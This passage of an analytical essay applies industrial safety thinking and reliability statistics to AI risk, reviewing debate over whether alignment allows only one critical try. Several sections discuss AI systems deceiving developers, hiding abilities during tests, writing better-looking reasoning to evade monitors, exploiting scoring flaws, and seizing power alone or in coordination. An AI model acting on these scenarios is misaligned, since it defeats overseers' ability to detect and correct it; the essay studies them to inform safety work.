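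Making a model's reasoning visible resembles simplifying. Kletz recommends translucent plastic storage tanks for some liquids, because the operator can see the level without relying on a gauge that might fail. Many AI models write out steps in words before they answer, and people or other programs can check those steps for signs of trouble. But the model produces these steps, so they are closer to a gauge than to a translucent wall. They may leave out what determined the answer, and penalising a model for bad reasoning may teach it to write better-looking reasoning. Insisting on readable steps could also mean giving up designs that reason faster in a form nobody can read. For now, readable steps are useful for monitoring a hazard, but they do not reduce it.

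### What a proof can cover

Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification, could make some of these limits much firmer. Suppose every request from an agent has to pass through a small program designed to forward only requests on an approved list. Engineers can try to prove that the program does this for every possible input. Because the proof depends only on the program's code, it holds however capable the model is. It doesn't show that the list is well chosen, that approved requests are harmless in combination, or that the model can't persuade an employee to add to the list.

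Proving that the model itself will behave well would require defining harm precisely and then reasoning about billions of parameters whose roles are mostly unknown. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) goes further and proves that no general method can exist. Suppose a program *f* reads the code of any agent and always prints "safe" or "unsafe". Someone could then build an agent that runs *f* on its own code. If *f* prints "unsafe", the agent makes a harmless request, and if *f* prints "safe", it makes a dangerous one, so *f* is wrong about this agent in either case.

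The theorem is correct, but it rules out less than the title suggests. It applies to a program that must give a verdict on every agent. A checker that can also return "not proved" can be right every time it labels an agent "safe", though it will reject some harmless agents. The paper argues that handling only some agents shifts the difficulty to recognising which ones qualify. This is a strong objection for someone who has to judge agents built by strangers, but it is weaker for developers because they can choose to build only what they can check. Nobody yet knows how to build a frontier model that way.

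The proof also requires that the agent can make at least one dangerous request. If the gate forwards none, the contrary agent can't do anything dangerous, and *f* could correctly print "safe" every time. The difficulty is then deciding which requests are dangerous, which again requires human judgement.

### Whether anyone will choose the safer design

Sometimes the property that makes something dangerous also makes it useful. Petrol is valuable because it burns. Knowledge of how viruses spread helps people make both vaccines and weapons, and customers want AI agents because the agents act on their own. Bengio and colleagues themselves note that the leading companies are increasingly focused on building agents that can do almost anything a person can.

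Most of the cyclohexane at Flixborough was only circulating, although chemical engineers would probably have said they needed their stocks of dangerous materials. In 1984 a leak of methyl isocyanate at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Kletz remarks that such chemicals were convenient to store but not essential, and many companies drastically cut their stocks after the leak. Developers could likewise ask whether a model's task needs each ability and permission they give it, or whether some are there only because nobody took them out. A customer-service model probably needs no virology, though a model for medical research might.

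Competition is the harder obstacle. Kletz describes Higee, a compact rotating machine that could halve the cost of distillation equipment and would hold much less hazardous liquid. Few companies bought it, because distillation was a small part of the cost of a plant and no project manager wanted to risk delays for a small saving. Higee spread slowly even though it was both safer and cheaper, so a safer design that makes an AI model less capable than its rivals will do worse if left to the market.

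The nuclear plants accepted new vessels despite the cost and lost production, but the Russian plants had ten accidents between 1953 and 1965 that pushed them to do so. Regulation can supply some of that pressure before accidents happen. Murphy and Ackroyd cite Contra Costa County, California, whose industrial safety law requires an analysis of inherently safer options. A similar rule for AI would apply to all competing developers and require each to explain why a model needed a dangerous ability before adding safeguards around it.

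## What a record without disaster can prove

### The rule of three

At the methyl isothiocyanate plant, operators left a heated pipe full of waste after every transfer for more than 20 years before it burst. Until then, they could have defended the practice by pointing to its record. A clean record is evidence, and simple arithmetic shows how strong it is.

Suppose that every trial has the same unknown probability *p* of failing, and that no trial affects another. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. By a common convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would have given the record less than a 5 per cent chance, so the largest value they keep is the one for which

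(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three says that after n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean trials, the bound is about 0.3 per cent. The real rate may be far lower, or zero, but if it were higher than the bound, the chance of a clean record would be less than about 5 per cent.

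The trials also have to be independent and alike. Suppose a tester runs a program 1,000 times but uses only ten different inputs, and the program always gives the same result for the same input. The record then counts as only ten trials, and the bound is about 26 per cent (the approximation is slightly off for so few trials).

### A billion hours

A commonly quoted requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. This is less strict than it sounds, because a system that only just meets it has about a 10 per cent chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. But by the rule of three, showing that a system meets the requirement takes about 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure, which is more than 340,000 years for a single machine.

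In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that testing alone could therefore never establish that critical software was this reliable. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, made the same argument using a target ten times as strict, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, testers running 10,000 copies of a system at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. These systems are so expensive that testers rarely have more than ten copies.

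One short cut is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over the first six faults. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 faults, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Testers find and remove the frequent faults first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

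Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Butler and Finelli show how a test can miss the common-cause failures that undermine this method. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, at least two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But suppose this actually happens once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent and so believe the system was more than 300 times as reliable as it was. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independent versions would have. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so even programmers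 who never meet tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

Testing works much better for a system that rarely has to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to finish the necessary testing in 16 days. They add that few of the systems they are concerned with receive inputs so rarely. Engineers can also avoid needing such extreme reliability from software. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, and separate safeguards have to provide the rest of the reliability the system needs.

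### What prior evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. To see how much this helps, Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a prior belief and revises it as evidence arrives. Someone with no useful prior belief watches a system run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for at least t more is then

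t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running another million.

In the simplest version of their formula, prior belief counts as hours already run without failure. An engineer who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000, has to start with a belief equivalent to 999,000 failure-free hours. Nearly all of the engineer's confidence then comes from whatever justified that belief.

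A development method's good history could justify some confidence in a new project that uses it. If all *n* of its past projects succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, the chance that the next will succeed can be estimated as (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes give 90 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is optimistic, because new projects differ from old ones and few methods have a measured record of producing extremely reliable software.

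Suppose an engineer is 90 per cent sure that a program has no dangerous faults, but doesn't know how often it would fail if it had one. After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 hours is at most 2.6 per cent, because a fault likely to cause a failure that soon would probably have caused one already. Over the next million hours, the chance could still be almost 10 per cent, because a fault that causes one failure in 100,000 hours would probably not have shown up in the test but would almost certainly cause a failure in that time. Prior evidence and testing together can therefore support a short period of use much better than a long one.

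Neither paper denies that extremely reliable systems exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches, which reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers knew how reliable the switches were because very many copies had been in use. They could learn from use because a failed switch can be repaired and the calls made again.

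### When the next use is different

A program that has worked at one site may fail often at another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from its measured reliability in another. Even a small chance that conditions have changed can outweigh a very good record.

Suppose a system has worked 10,000 times without failing, so the bound is 0.03 per cent. There is a 5 per cent chance that the next use will be unlike the earlier ones, and in that case the risk of failure is 10 per cent. The total risk, taking the bound as the risk of an ordinary use, is

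0.95 × 0.03% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.03% + 0.5% ≈ 0.53%.

This is nearly 18 times the bound. Another 90,000 familiar uses without disaster would reduce the total only to about 0.50 per cent, while halving the chance of an unfamiliar use would reduce it to about 0.28 per cent. Effort is therefore better spent on checking whether conditions have changed, or on keeping them the same.

The weak point is the 5 and 10 per cent, because the record contains no unfamiliar uses from which to estimate them. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious method, which involves estimating the probability that an assumption holds and assuming that every violation causes a failure. Here that would put the risk at about 5 per cent. Anyone who relies on test results for an AI model faces the same uncertainty if the distribution of inputs may shift between testing and use.

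A repair changes conditions too, because a programmer who corrects one fault may accidentally introduce another, possibly worse. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident that this has not happened except to run the repaired program for a long time, so the failure-free hours before the repair no longer count in full.

### Small risks taken many times

A risk that is acceptable once may not be acceptable if taken repeatedly. If each of *n* independent trials has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 1 per cent risk taken 100 times, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

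The same formula shows that the rule of three gives little assurance about a long series of future trials. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.3 per cent, and at that rate the next 1,000 trials would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure.

A critical try is an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt. When every step in a series is a critical try, the chance of getting through the whole series is the product of the chances of surviving each step:

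(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

For an endless series, this product stays above zero only if every risk is below 100 per cent and the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. Since 1 − p is never more than e⁻ᵖ, the product is never more than e raised to minus the sum of the risks. If the sum grows without limit, the chance of survival therefore falls to zero. If the sum is finite, the risks after some point add up to less than one half. The chance of failing at any of those steps cannot exceed their sum, so the chance of surviving all of them is more than one half.

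It isn't enough for the risks to approach zero. The table compares three series that all start at 10 per cent.

| Risk at each step | Survive 10 steps | Survive 100 | Survive 1,000,000 | Survive forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%… | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%… (10% divided by the number of the step) | 74% | 59% | 24% | 0 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%… (half the previous risk) | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

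The risks in the middle row become tiny, but their sum grows without limit. The risks also decline very slowly, so someone who cares only about the next hundred steps may not mind which of the last two rows describes the future.

A longer record without disaster does not by itself move anyone into the bottom row. In Littlewood and Strigini's formula for someone with no prior belief, the estimated risk per hour is inversely proportional to the hours survived, much as in the middle row, and the chance of lasting t more hours goes to zero as t grows. To justify confidence in indefinite survival, people need some reason to think they are making the risk itself fall faster than that, for example by removing hazards.

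### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

Some disasters cannot appear in anyone's past because they would have left no one alive to observe it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who judge the risk of such disasters by their past frequency will underestimate it.

Their example is an eruption like the one at Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. Suppose such an eruption has a 50 per cent chance of occurring in a million years, and people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Of 1,000 possible histories of that length, 500 have no eruption. The other 500 have one, and people survive in 50 of them. That leaves 550 histories with observers, of which only 50, or 1 in 11, include an eruption. The true chance, 1 in 2, is 5.5 times as high. If eruptions always killed everyone, every surviving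 observer would find no eruptions in the record, however common they were.

Ćirković and colleagues call the unobservable part of the past the anthropic shadow. They think it affects estimates for asteroid impacts, huge eruptions, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares, insofar as they rely on traces found on Earth. Estimates based on other evidence are less affected. For example, astronomers can judge the danger from a passing black hole by studying the Sun's neighbourhood.

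Ćirković and colleagues also apply the idea to particle colliders. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether a collider might trigger a collapse of the vacuum, a change in the state of empty space that would destroy the Earth and spread outward. They pointed out that cosmic rays produce more violent collisions, which the Earth and Moon have survived for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this should not reassure us, since nobody could have observed any other outcome.

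### Whether the shadow misleads anyone

The count of 550 histories is correct, but it starts from a known eruption rate. Someone looking at the geological record is trying to find the rate. Suppose the Earth is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 50 per cent chance of an eruption in the period, or quiet, with a 10 per cent chance. Eruptions still kill everyone nine times in ten. Here are 1,000 possible histories of each kind:

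| | Dangerous | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 900 |
| Eruption, people survive | 50 | 10 |
| Eruption, nobody survives | 450 | 90 |

If an observer finds no past eruption, that record fits 900 histories in which the Earth is quiet and 500 in which it is dangerous. The observer should therefore raise the probability that the Earth is quiet from 50 to 64 per cent.

Correcting for the shadow by comparing only the histories with survivors understates the evidence for a quiet Earth. Among those histories, the record is clean in 500 of 550 (91 per cent) on a dangerous Earth and 900 of 910 (99 per cent) on a quiet one. A clean record is almost equally likely on either Earth, so it raises the probability that the Earth is quiet only to 52 per cent. But people survive in 910 of the quiet histories and only 550 of the dangerous ones, so being alive is already evidence of a quiet Earth.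 Including that evidence brings the probability back to 64 per cent.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, makes this objection in general form and calls the mistake a kind of base-rate neglect. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's past and would exist whatever had happened here. The Martian could have discovered a fatal eruption, so there is no anthropic shadow. A person on Earth who knows the same history has the same evidence about eruptions, and Thomas argues that the two should reach the same estimate.

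Survival is evidence about risk, though a defender of the anthropic shadow might insist otherwise because nobody can observe their own absence. *Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022) tests this objection with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and lives. If survival conveys nothing, the player should be willing to switch guns for the next round. But players who keep the same gun have about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, while those who switch have about a 1 in 1,000 chance. A player who ignores their own survival will probably die, whatever the right theory of observers.

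The choice can greatly change real estimates. In *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, Jessica Taylor (2023) supposes that the Cold War had either a 99 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, with the two equally likely beforehand. Survival was 90 times as likely under the lower risk, so the probability of the higher one falls from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the shadow made survival uninformative, it would stay at 50 per cent. Taylor gets about 1 per cent under both main theories of how to reason about one's own existence. One treats a person as a random draw from the observers in whatever universe is real, and the other also favours universes with more observers.

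Crisford identifies two further assumptions that bring the shadow back. The first is that a great many inhabited planets share the same unknown eruption rate. Some would have survivors whether the rate was high or low, so the mere existence of survivors is no evidence about the rate. The second is that people should think of themselves as random draws from only those observers who live at the same stage of their planet's history. Together these assumptions give 52 per cent. The second is harder to defend. Crisford points out that it's unclear what "the same stage" would mean for another species, and that if the group also includes observers from other times, the correction no longer works as claimed. Thomas accepts that philosophers still disagree about how a person's own existence bears on ordinary probabilities. Even so, a correction that depends on such a specific choice of group is a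 poor reason to discard a clean record.

These objections don't apply to ordinary survivorship bias, which comes from studying only those who lasted. In Thomas's example, a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who all eat a Mediterranean diet. Their long lives are no evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose them for having lived so long. If the researcher had chosen them in their youth and all ten had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence. A collection of accident reports would have the same fault as the sample chosen for old age if it came only from crews who got home.

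The dispute makes little difference to the estimated risk of vacuum collapse. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) looked for a limit that did not rely on survival. If collapses were frequent, observers would probably live on a planet that had formed early, but the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. From this, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 95 per cent confidence that the average time between collapses is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas instead counts the universe's 13.7 billion years without a collapse as evidence and divides by three, following the rule of three, to get a minimum of 4.5 billion years.

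## The argument that alignment allows only one critical try

A clean record loses much of its value when the next use is unlike the earlier ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written about alignment since the early 2000s, thinks AI developers face this difficulty in its worst form. He gave the argument in 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He returned to it at greater length on 4 May 2026, because he thought critics kept answering something else. It has four steps:

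1. At some point developers will run an AI system that could, if misaligned, prevent anyone from correcting it, most simply by killing everyone.
2. People can survive a failed experiment only on systems that could not do this.
3. The dangerous system and its circumstances will differ from the safe ones in ways that affect how it behaves.
4. The first dangerous system therefore has to be aligned well enough on the strength of lessons drawn from safe ones.

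Yudkowsky's standard for aligning a system "well enough" is low. In 2022 he wrote that he would accept a powerful system with less than a 50% chance of killing a billion people. He also thinks the problem is solvable, and that scientists would find out which ideas work if they had a century and unlimited retries.

The second step is nearly a truism, and the third contains most of the argument's content. Yudkowsky compares it to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The borrower may be the same person both times, but knows that ten dollars isn't worth stealing. A weak AI system that behaves well may likewise have had nothing to gain by behaving badly. The experiment's safety is then one of the ways it differs from the critical try, so better experiments can reduce the differences but cannot eliminate them.

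Yudkowsky accepts that people learn from experiments. He says that space engineers learned a great deal from earlier probes and would have failed sooner without them, but that they still sometimes had not learned enough. He can predict disaster from the four steps only by adding a fifth premise, that the lessons from safe systems will fall short.

Part of Yudkowsky's argument concerns deception. If alignment problems appear one after another as AI becomes more capable, and the ability to deceive developers emerges about halfway through, then about half the problems would first appear in systems able to hide them. Developers could try to provoke the later problems in weaker models, but they would have to guess the right problems and find solutions that still worked on stronger systems. They would also be short of time. Yudkowsky supposed that five other developers would reach a dangerous level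 of capability within two years of the first.

### Two spacecraft and a line of forts

The 2026 essay supports the third step with three historical failures. The first is the loss of Viking 1, which landed on Mars on 20 July 1976. In November 1982 engineers sent the lander new software to manage its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, which left engineers no way to get a correction to it. *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded*, from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, reports that engineers sent commands for several months without success.

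Yudkowsky gets one detail wrong when he writes that the antenna no longer pointed at the orbiter, the companion craft circling Mars. *On this day in space! Aug. 7, 1980* reports that controllers had switched the orbiter off on 7 August 1980. JPL's *Viking Orbiter 1 Mission Concluded* explains that they did so because it was running out of the gas that kept it facing the right way. By 1982 the lander was sending its data straight to Earth, according to *Viking 1 shuts down*. This doesn't affect his point that an error can disable the means of correcting errors. An AI company that plans to retrain or switch off a misbehaving model relies on such a means.

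Viking 1 is poor evidence about first attempts, though. It was the first spacecraft to make a fully successful landing on Mars, and nobody could have repaired it if the landing had gone wrong. It then worked for more than six years. The mission ended because of a mistake made on Earth, which a rehearsal on a duplicate might have caught.

Mars Observer fits the argument better. NASA launched the $813 million probe in September 1992 and lost contact with it eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that propellant vapour leaked past valves during the long flight, collected in the pipes and reacted. Yudkowsky says this happened as the engine restarted, but NASA's investigators thought a pipe had burst earlier, while the craft was pressurising its fuel tanks. Controllers had turned the transmitter off for that operation, as planned,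 so there is no record of the failure. The investigators also criticised the project for relying too much on equipment and procedures developed for satellites near Earth.

The engineers understood the relevant physics extremely well, but the mission still failed because of a distribution shift. No ground test had combined a vacuum, weightlessness and eleven months of waiting. But NASA could try again, and in 1996 it launched another orbiter carrying several of the same instruments.

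The third case is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building along its eastern border in 1929. In Yudkowsky's telling, French planners left the Ardennes forest lightly defended because they expected any attack there to be slow enough for them to respond. In May 1940 the Germans came through faster than expected, and France fell before it could use what it had learned. He uses the case to argue against people who are reassured by the idea that AI will advance gradually. The German army also arrived one unit at a time, but France could not rebuild its forts between one unit and the next.

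Military historians, however, say France built the forts to push any German attack north into Belgium, where the French field army would be waiting. The forts largely did this, but the army lost the battle because the main German attack came through the Ardennes, to its south. French war games had suggested that the Germans could get through the forest, but the high command dismissed the warning. The case is therefore partly an example of ignoring evidence, as at Chernobyl, and only partly one of being unable to get it.

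The French defeat in 1940 is most useful to the argument because France had an opponent. The German army looked for the weak place in the French plan, and a misaligned AI might similarly look for the conditions that nobody tested, which a leaking valve can't do. On the other hand, Germany's plan was also a first attempt, and it worked. Allies also reversed the French defeat by liberating the country in 1944, although humanity would have no allies to do that.

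All three examples come from a search for failures, so they don't show how often first attempts fail. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, gives the moon landing as an example of a first attempt that succeeded. He writes that people manage such things by practising where less is at stake, in conditions similar enough to learn from. Two months before the landing, for instance, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and came back. The moon was the same for the rehearsal as for the landing, but an AI that can recognise a test might behave differently during it.

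Yudkowsky responds to successes like this by arguing that good engineers in unforgiving fields attempt only what should work according to established science. He says an aerospace engineer asked for a contagious virus that safely stops people ageing would decline, however careful NASA's procedures are. He puts superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in the same class as the virus. If he is right, the record of spacecraft gives too much hope for alignment. The Los Alamos crews also had a theory, which predicted that 1/M would reach zero at the point of danger, and nobody has an equivalent for alignment.

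### When trial and error stops working

Trial and error can also fail when there is no single dramatic test. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, describes several ways this can happen in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022).

Trying to remove a problem may hide it. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop reporting errors, so the number falls, but customers have as much trouble as before. He thinks training a model on people's ratings of its answers has the same effect, because it rewards any fault the raters overlook. He therefore calls the method uniquely terrible. That seems too strong, since he grants that it also removes real faults, and developers can look for the hidden ones by other means. But a drop in visible problems is weak evidence of alignment if training has selected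 for problems that people don't see.

People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator and gets one that works perfectly, but nobody thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Running more generators in more garages would not reveal that danger until somebody built the bomb.

He uses leaded petrol as an example of slow feedback. It made engines run better, but a laboratory test would have had to last decades to reveal what the fumes did to the people breathing them. Manufacturers did have some warning, because lead was already a known poison and several workers died making the additive in 1924. The harm to the wider public still took decades to establish.

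A comment in the debate over Yudkowsky's essay suggests treating such cases as a matter of time. If a deadline is T years away, and it takes t years to build something, see it fail and understand why, the number of tries is about

n = T/t.

An approaching asteroid might leave time for five attempts to deflect it, or one, or none, depending on how early astronomers see it and how fast engineers can work. A critical try differs because the attempt itself prevents further attempts. But a shortage of time can have the same practical effect. If a flaw in AI systems takes 20 years to show and dangerous systems are ten years away, developers get no tries at fixing that flaw before those systems arrive, even though each failure would be mild. Faster research shortens only part of t, the time each try takes, because it cannot make a slow harm appear sooner. Delaying the dangerous systems increases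 T, the time available, which helps with every kind of flaw.

Wentworth concludes that researchers should concentrate on situations in which trial and error fails, because people will probably survive the others anyway. This is reasonable advice about where effort is most needed. But the argument doesn't show that such situations are likely, and it assumes that developers will bother to use trial and error where it could work.

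### Learning before the critical try

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that there will be a critical try but disagrees that people can learn little about alignment before it, and he accuses Yudkowsky of sliding from the first claim to the second. Yudkowsky rejects the charge in his 2026 essay. He does say in his 2022 list that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but nearly everything he then says about the value of that information is discouraging, so Christiano's reading was understandable.

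Christiano points out that researchers can already work on many problems where failure is safe. They can study small-scale examples of misalignment, try to meet standards for understanding a model's internals that are still out of reach, and study deception in models too weak to do harm with it. Christiano thinks the other problems that a deceptive model might conceal hardly change the odds, because people lose anyway if nobody solves deception, and solving it would reveal those problems so that researchers could work on them. This is a good reply if people can tell when they have solved deception, but the third step still applies to a remedy tested only on weak deceivers.

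He also expects no large jump in ability. Developers keep training their systems as ability rises, so alignment has to carry over only from each stage to a slightly more capable one. A system that hid its abilities while waiting for a chance to act would do badly in training that rewards impressive work, so training would tend to select against it. Before any AI can do something decisive, people should therefore have seen other AIs do things nearly as striking.

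How much this helps depends on what people can observe along the way. If they fear that a bomb of a certain size will set fire to the atmosphere, they learn little from exploding smaller ones unless those explosions reveal something about the conditions for the fire. The danger from a misaligned AI might well grow smoothly while its behaviour stayed impeccable until it had a good chance of success. As Christiano points out, training makes it harder for a system to hide what it can do, but this helps less against a system that displays all its abilities and hides only what it wants.

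The most hopeful point in his reply is that AI should be able to speed up alignment research, by producing ideas and finding their faults, well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. People would have to check the work, but he thinks that in almost every field checking work is much easier than producing it.

Wentworth gives a counterexample to this. A medieval lord watches a stranger mix an odd powder. One adviser says it will explode, and another says the ceremony lets the stranger see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to judge between them, and testing the powder himself would mean mixing explosives on the instructions of someone he has no reason to trust. Checking a claim is easy when there is a quick, safe test. Many claims about today's models can be tested this way, so AI could speed up a good deal of alignment research in the way Christiano expects, but there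 is no such test for whether a method will work on the first dangerous system.

### What would make a try critical

Carlsmith asks whether there has to be a critical try at all, but first distinguishes a try that is critical from one that is likely to fail. Drinking from a bottle of water is a critical try because the water could contain a deadly poison, but people don't worry because it almost certainly doesn't. A novel AI system could be safe in the same way, since ordinary training might not produce misaligned systems that scheme for power. Developers would then avoid disaster without having solved anything, but they would still have taken a serious risk if they had no good reason to believe this beforehand.

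He then ties the idea to a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying. The critical try comes when AI first has this advantage, because from then on people's survival depends on what AI chooses rather than on what it is able to do. Carlsmith distinguishes four forms:

| Who could take over | What it would require | Prospects of avoiding the situation |
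|---|---|---|
| One AI alone | That AI tries | Fairly good, if the rest of the world stays strong relative to any single AI |
| A group of AIs acting together | All of them try, and they coordinate | Worse, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
| Separate AIs seeking power at about the same time | Something sets them all off within a short period | Worse still, because preventing them from communicating is not enough |
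| Separate AIs seeking power over a long period | People fail to reverse one seizure after another | Better than for a short period, because people have time to respond to each |

People usually picture the situation in the first row when they read Yudkowsky's first step. Carlsmith thinks people can plausibly prevent that situation and ought to try. But protection against a superhuman hacker may require a superhuman AI defender, which would create the situation in the second row instead. As safeguards, the AI defenders are vulnerable to common-cause failure. A war or a natural disaster might make seizing power newly attractive to many AIs at once, or one AI's visible attempt might prompt others to join in. Tools that don't pursue goals, or technology that people can check for themselves, could provide some of the protection and reduce reliance on AI defenders.

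Developers may not recognise the critical try when it comes. An AI's chance of taking over would probably rise gradually over successive systems, without jumping from impossible to certain. Developers who pass one critical try might also face another, since a more powerful system might follow and need to be safe as well. Carlsmith adds that many safety cases, especially in the near term, will rest on the claim that a model *could not* do some terrible thing even if it tried. If that claim is wrong, relying on it is also a critical try, whatever the model's intentions.

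### Failures that are not bids for power

Not every misaligned system would try to take over. A model may exploit a flaw in the way its developers score it, or apply a lesson from training where it doesn't belong. Such failures can be costly, but people survive them and can correct the model. One way to see how much this matters is to write the risk from the first dangerous system as a product:

chance of misalignment × chance that a misaligned system seeks power × chance that it succeeds.

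If these three probabilities are 50, 20 and 50 per cent, the risk is 5 per cent. If each is 90 per cent, the risk is about 73 per cent. So someone can think alignment has an even chance of failing and still think disaster is unlikely.

The product leaves out one route, however. Wentworth quotes an earlier essay by Christiano in which AI systems pursue things that are easy to measure, such as profits or the number of reported crimes, and get better at improving the measure instead of what it stands for. People gradually lose the ability to see what is happening or to change it, without any plot or seizure of power. This failure would be irreversible, but no single moment would count as a critical try.

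A takeover would also be a first attempt for the AI. It would have no other civilisation to practise on and no data on how people respond to such an attempt. If it failed, people would have caught a misaligned system in the act, and they could learn more from that than from almost any other failure.

Defenders of the single-try argument answer that having only one try at taking over would put little pressure on a much more capable AI, just as an expert would be under little pressure in a single game of chess against a small child. But the first system capable of taking over would probably be only just capable of it, so its success might be far from certain. It could wait for better odds, but its developers might then replace it with a system that had different goals.

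The two sides are in different positions, though, because people cannot recover from one successful attempt, while a failed attempt may leave other AI systems free to try. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success and people learned nothing in between, seven attempts would be more likely than not to include a success. An attempt might also fail without anyone noticing, or look so clumsy that the company treated it as an ordinary security breach. People would benefit from the AI's failures only if they recognised them and acted on them.

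### Whether safety measures make the fall worse

If small failures teach us so much, preventing them may do harm. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne develop an extreme version of this argument in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would be wrong, because it won't prevent the fall and will help her climb high enough for the fall to kill her.

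Their argument about AI has the same structure. A serious failure, which they define as one that kills at least 10,000 people, is sure to happen eventually. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse they expect the result to be. Safety measures make AI likely to be more powerful by then, so they make things worse.

An invented example shows when this holds. Suppose developers build three generations of AI, and a failure does 1 unit of harm in the first generation, 10 in the second and 100 in the third. The table gives the expected harm for three levels of safety. In the middle column, development ends at the first failure, while in the last column it continues despite failures.

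| Chance of failure in each generation | Expected harm if the first failure ends development | Expected harm if development continues |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.5 | 55.5 |
| 25% | 16.2 | 27.8 |
| 10% | 9.1 | 11.1 |

In the middle column, cutting the chance of failure from 50 to 25 per cent makes matters slightly worse, even though failure isn't certain there. The argument therefore has some substance. But cutting the chance to 10 per cent makes matters much better, so the outcome depends on how good the safety measures are. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that they can be good enough. They argue that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that it requires precision while destruction does not. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, a chance lapse would eventually allow a disaster.

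The last column depends on a further assumption, that an early failure stops or changes what developers do next. If it doesn't, preventing the failure is pure gain. Cappelen and colleagues recognise this in their example of a terrorist who will attack a village, a town and a city. Allowing the attack on the village accomplishes nothing if the other attacks go ahead anyway. They reply that losing the village might lead to better security in the town. Yet they also argue that human institutions adapt too slowly for learning from AI failures to help much. An early disaster can be worth having only if people respond to it well, and people who respond that well could also learn from much smaller failures.

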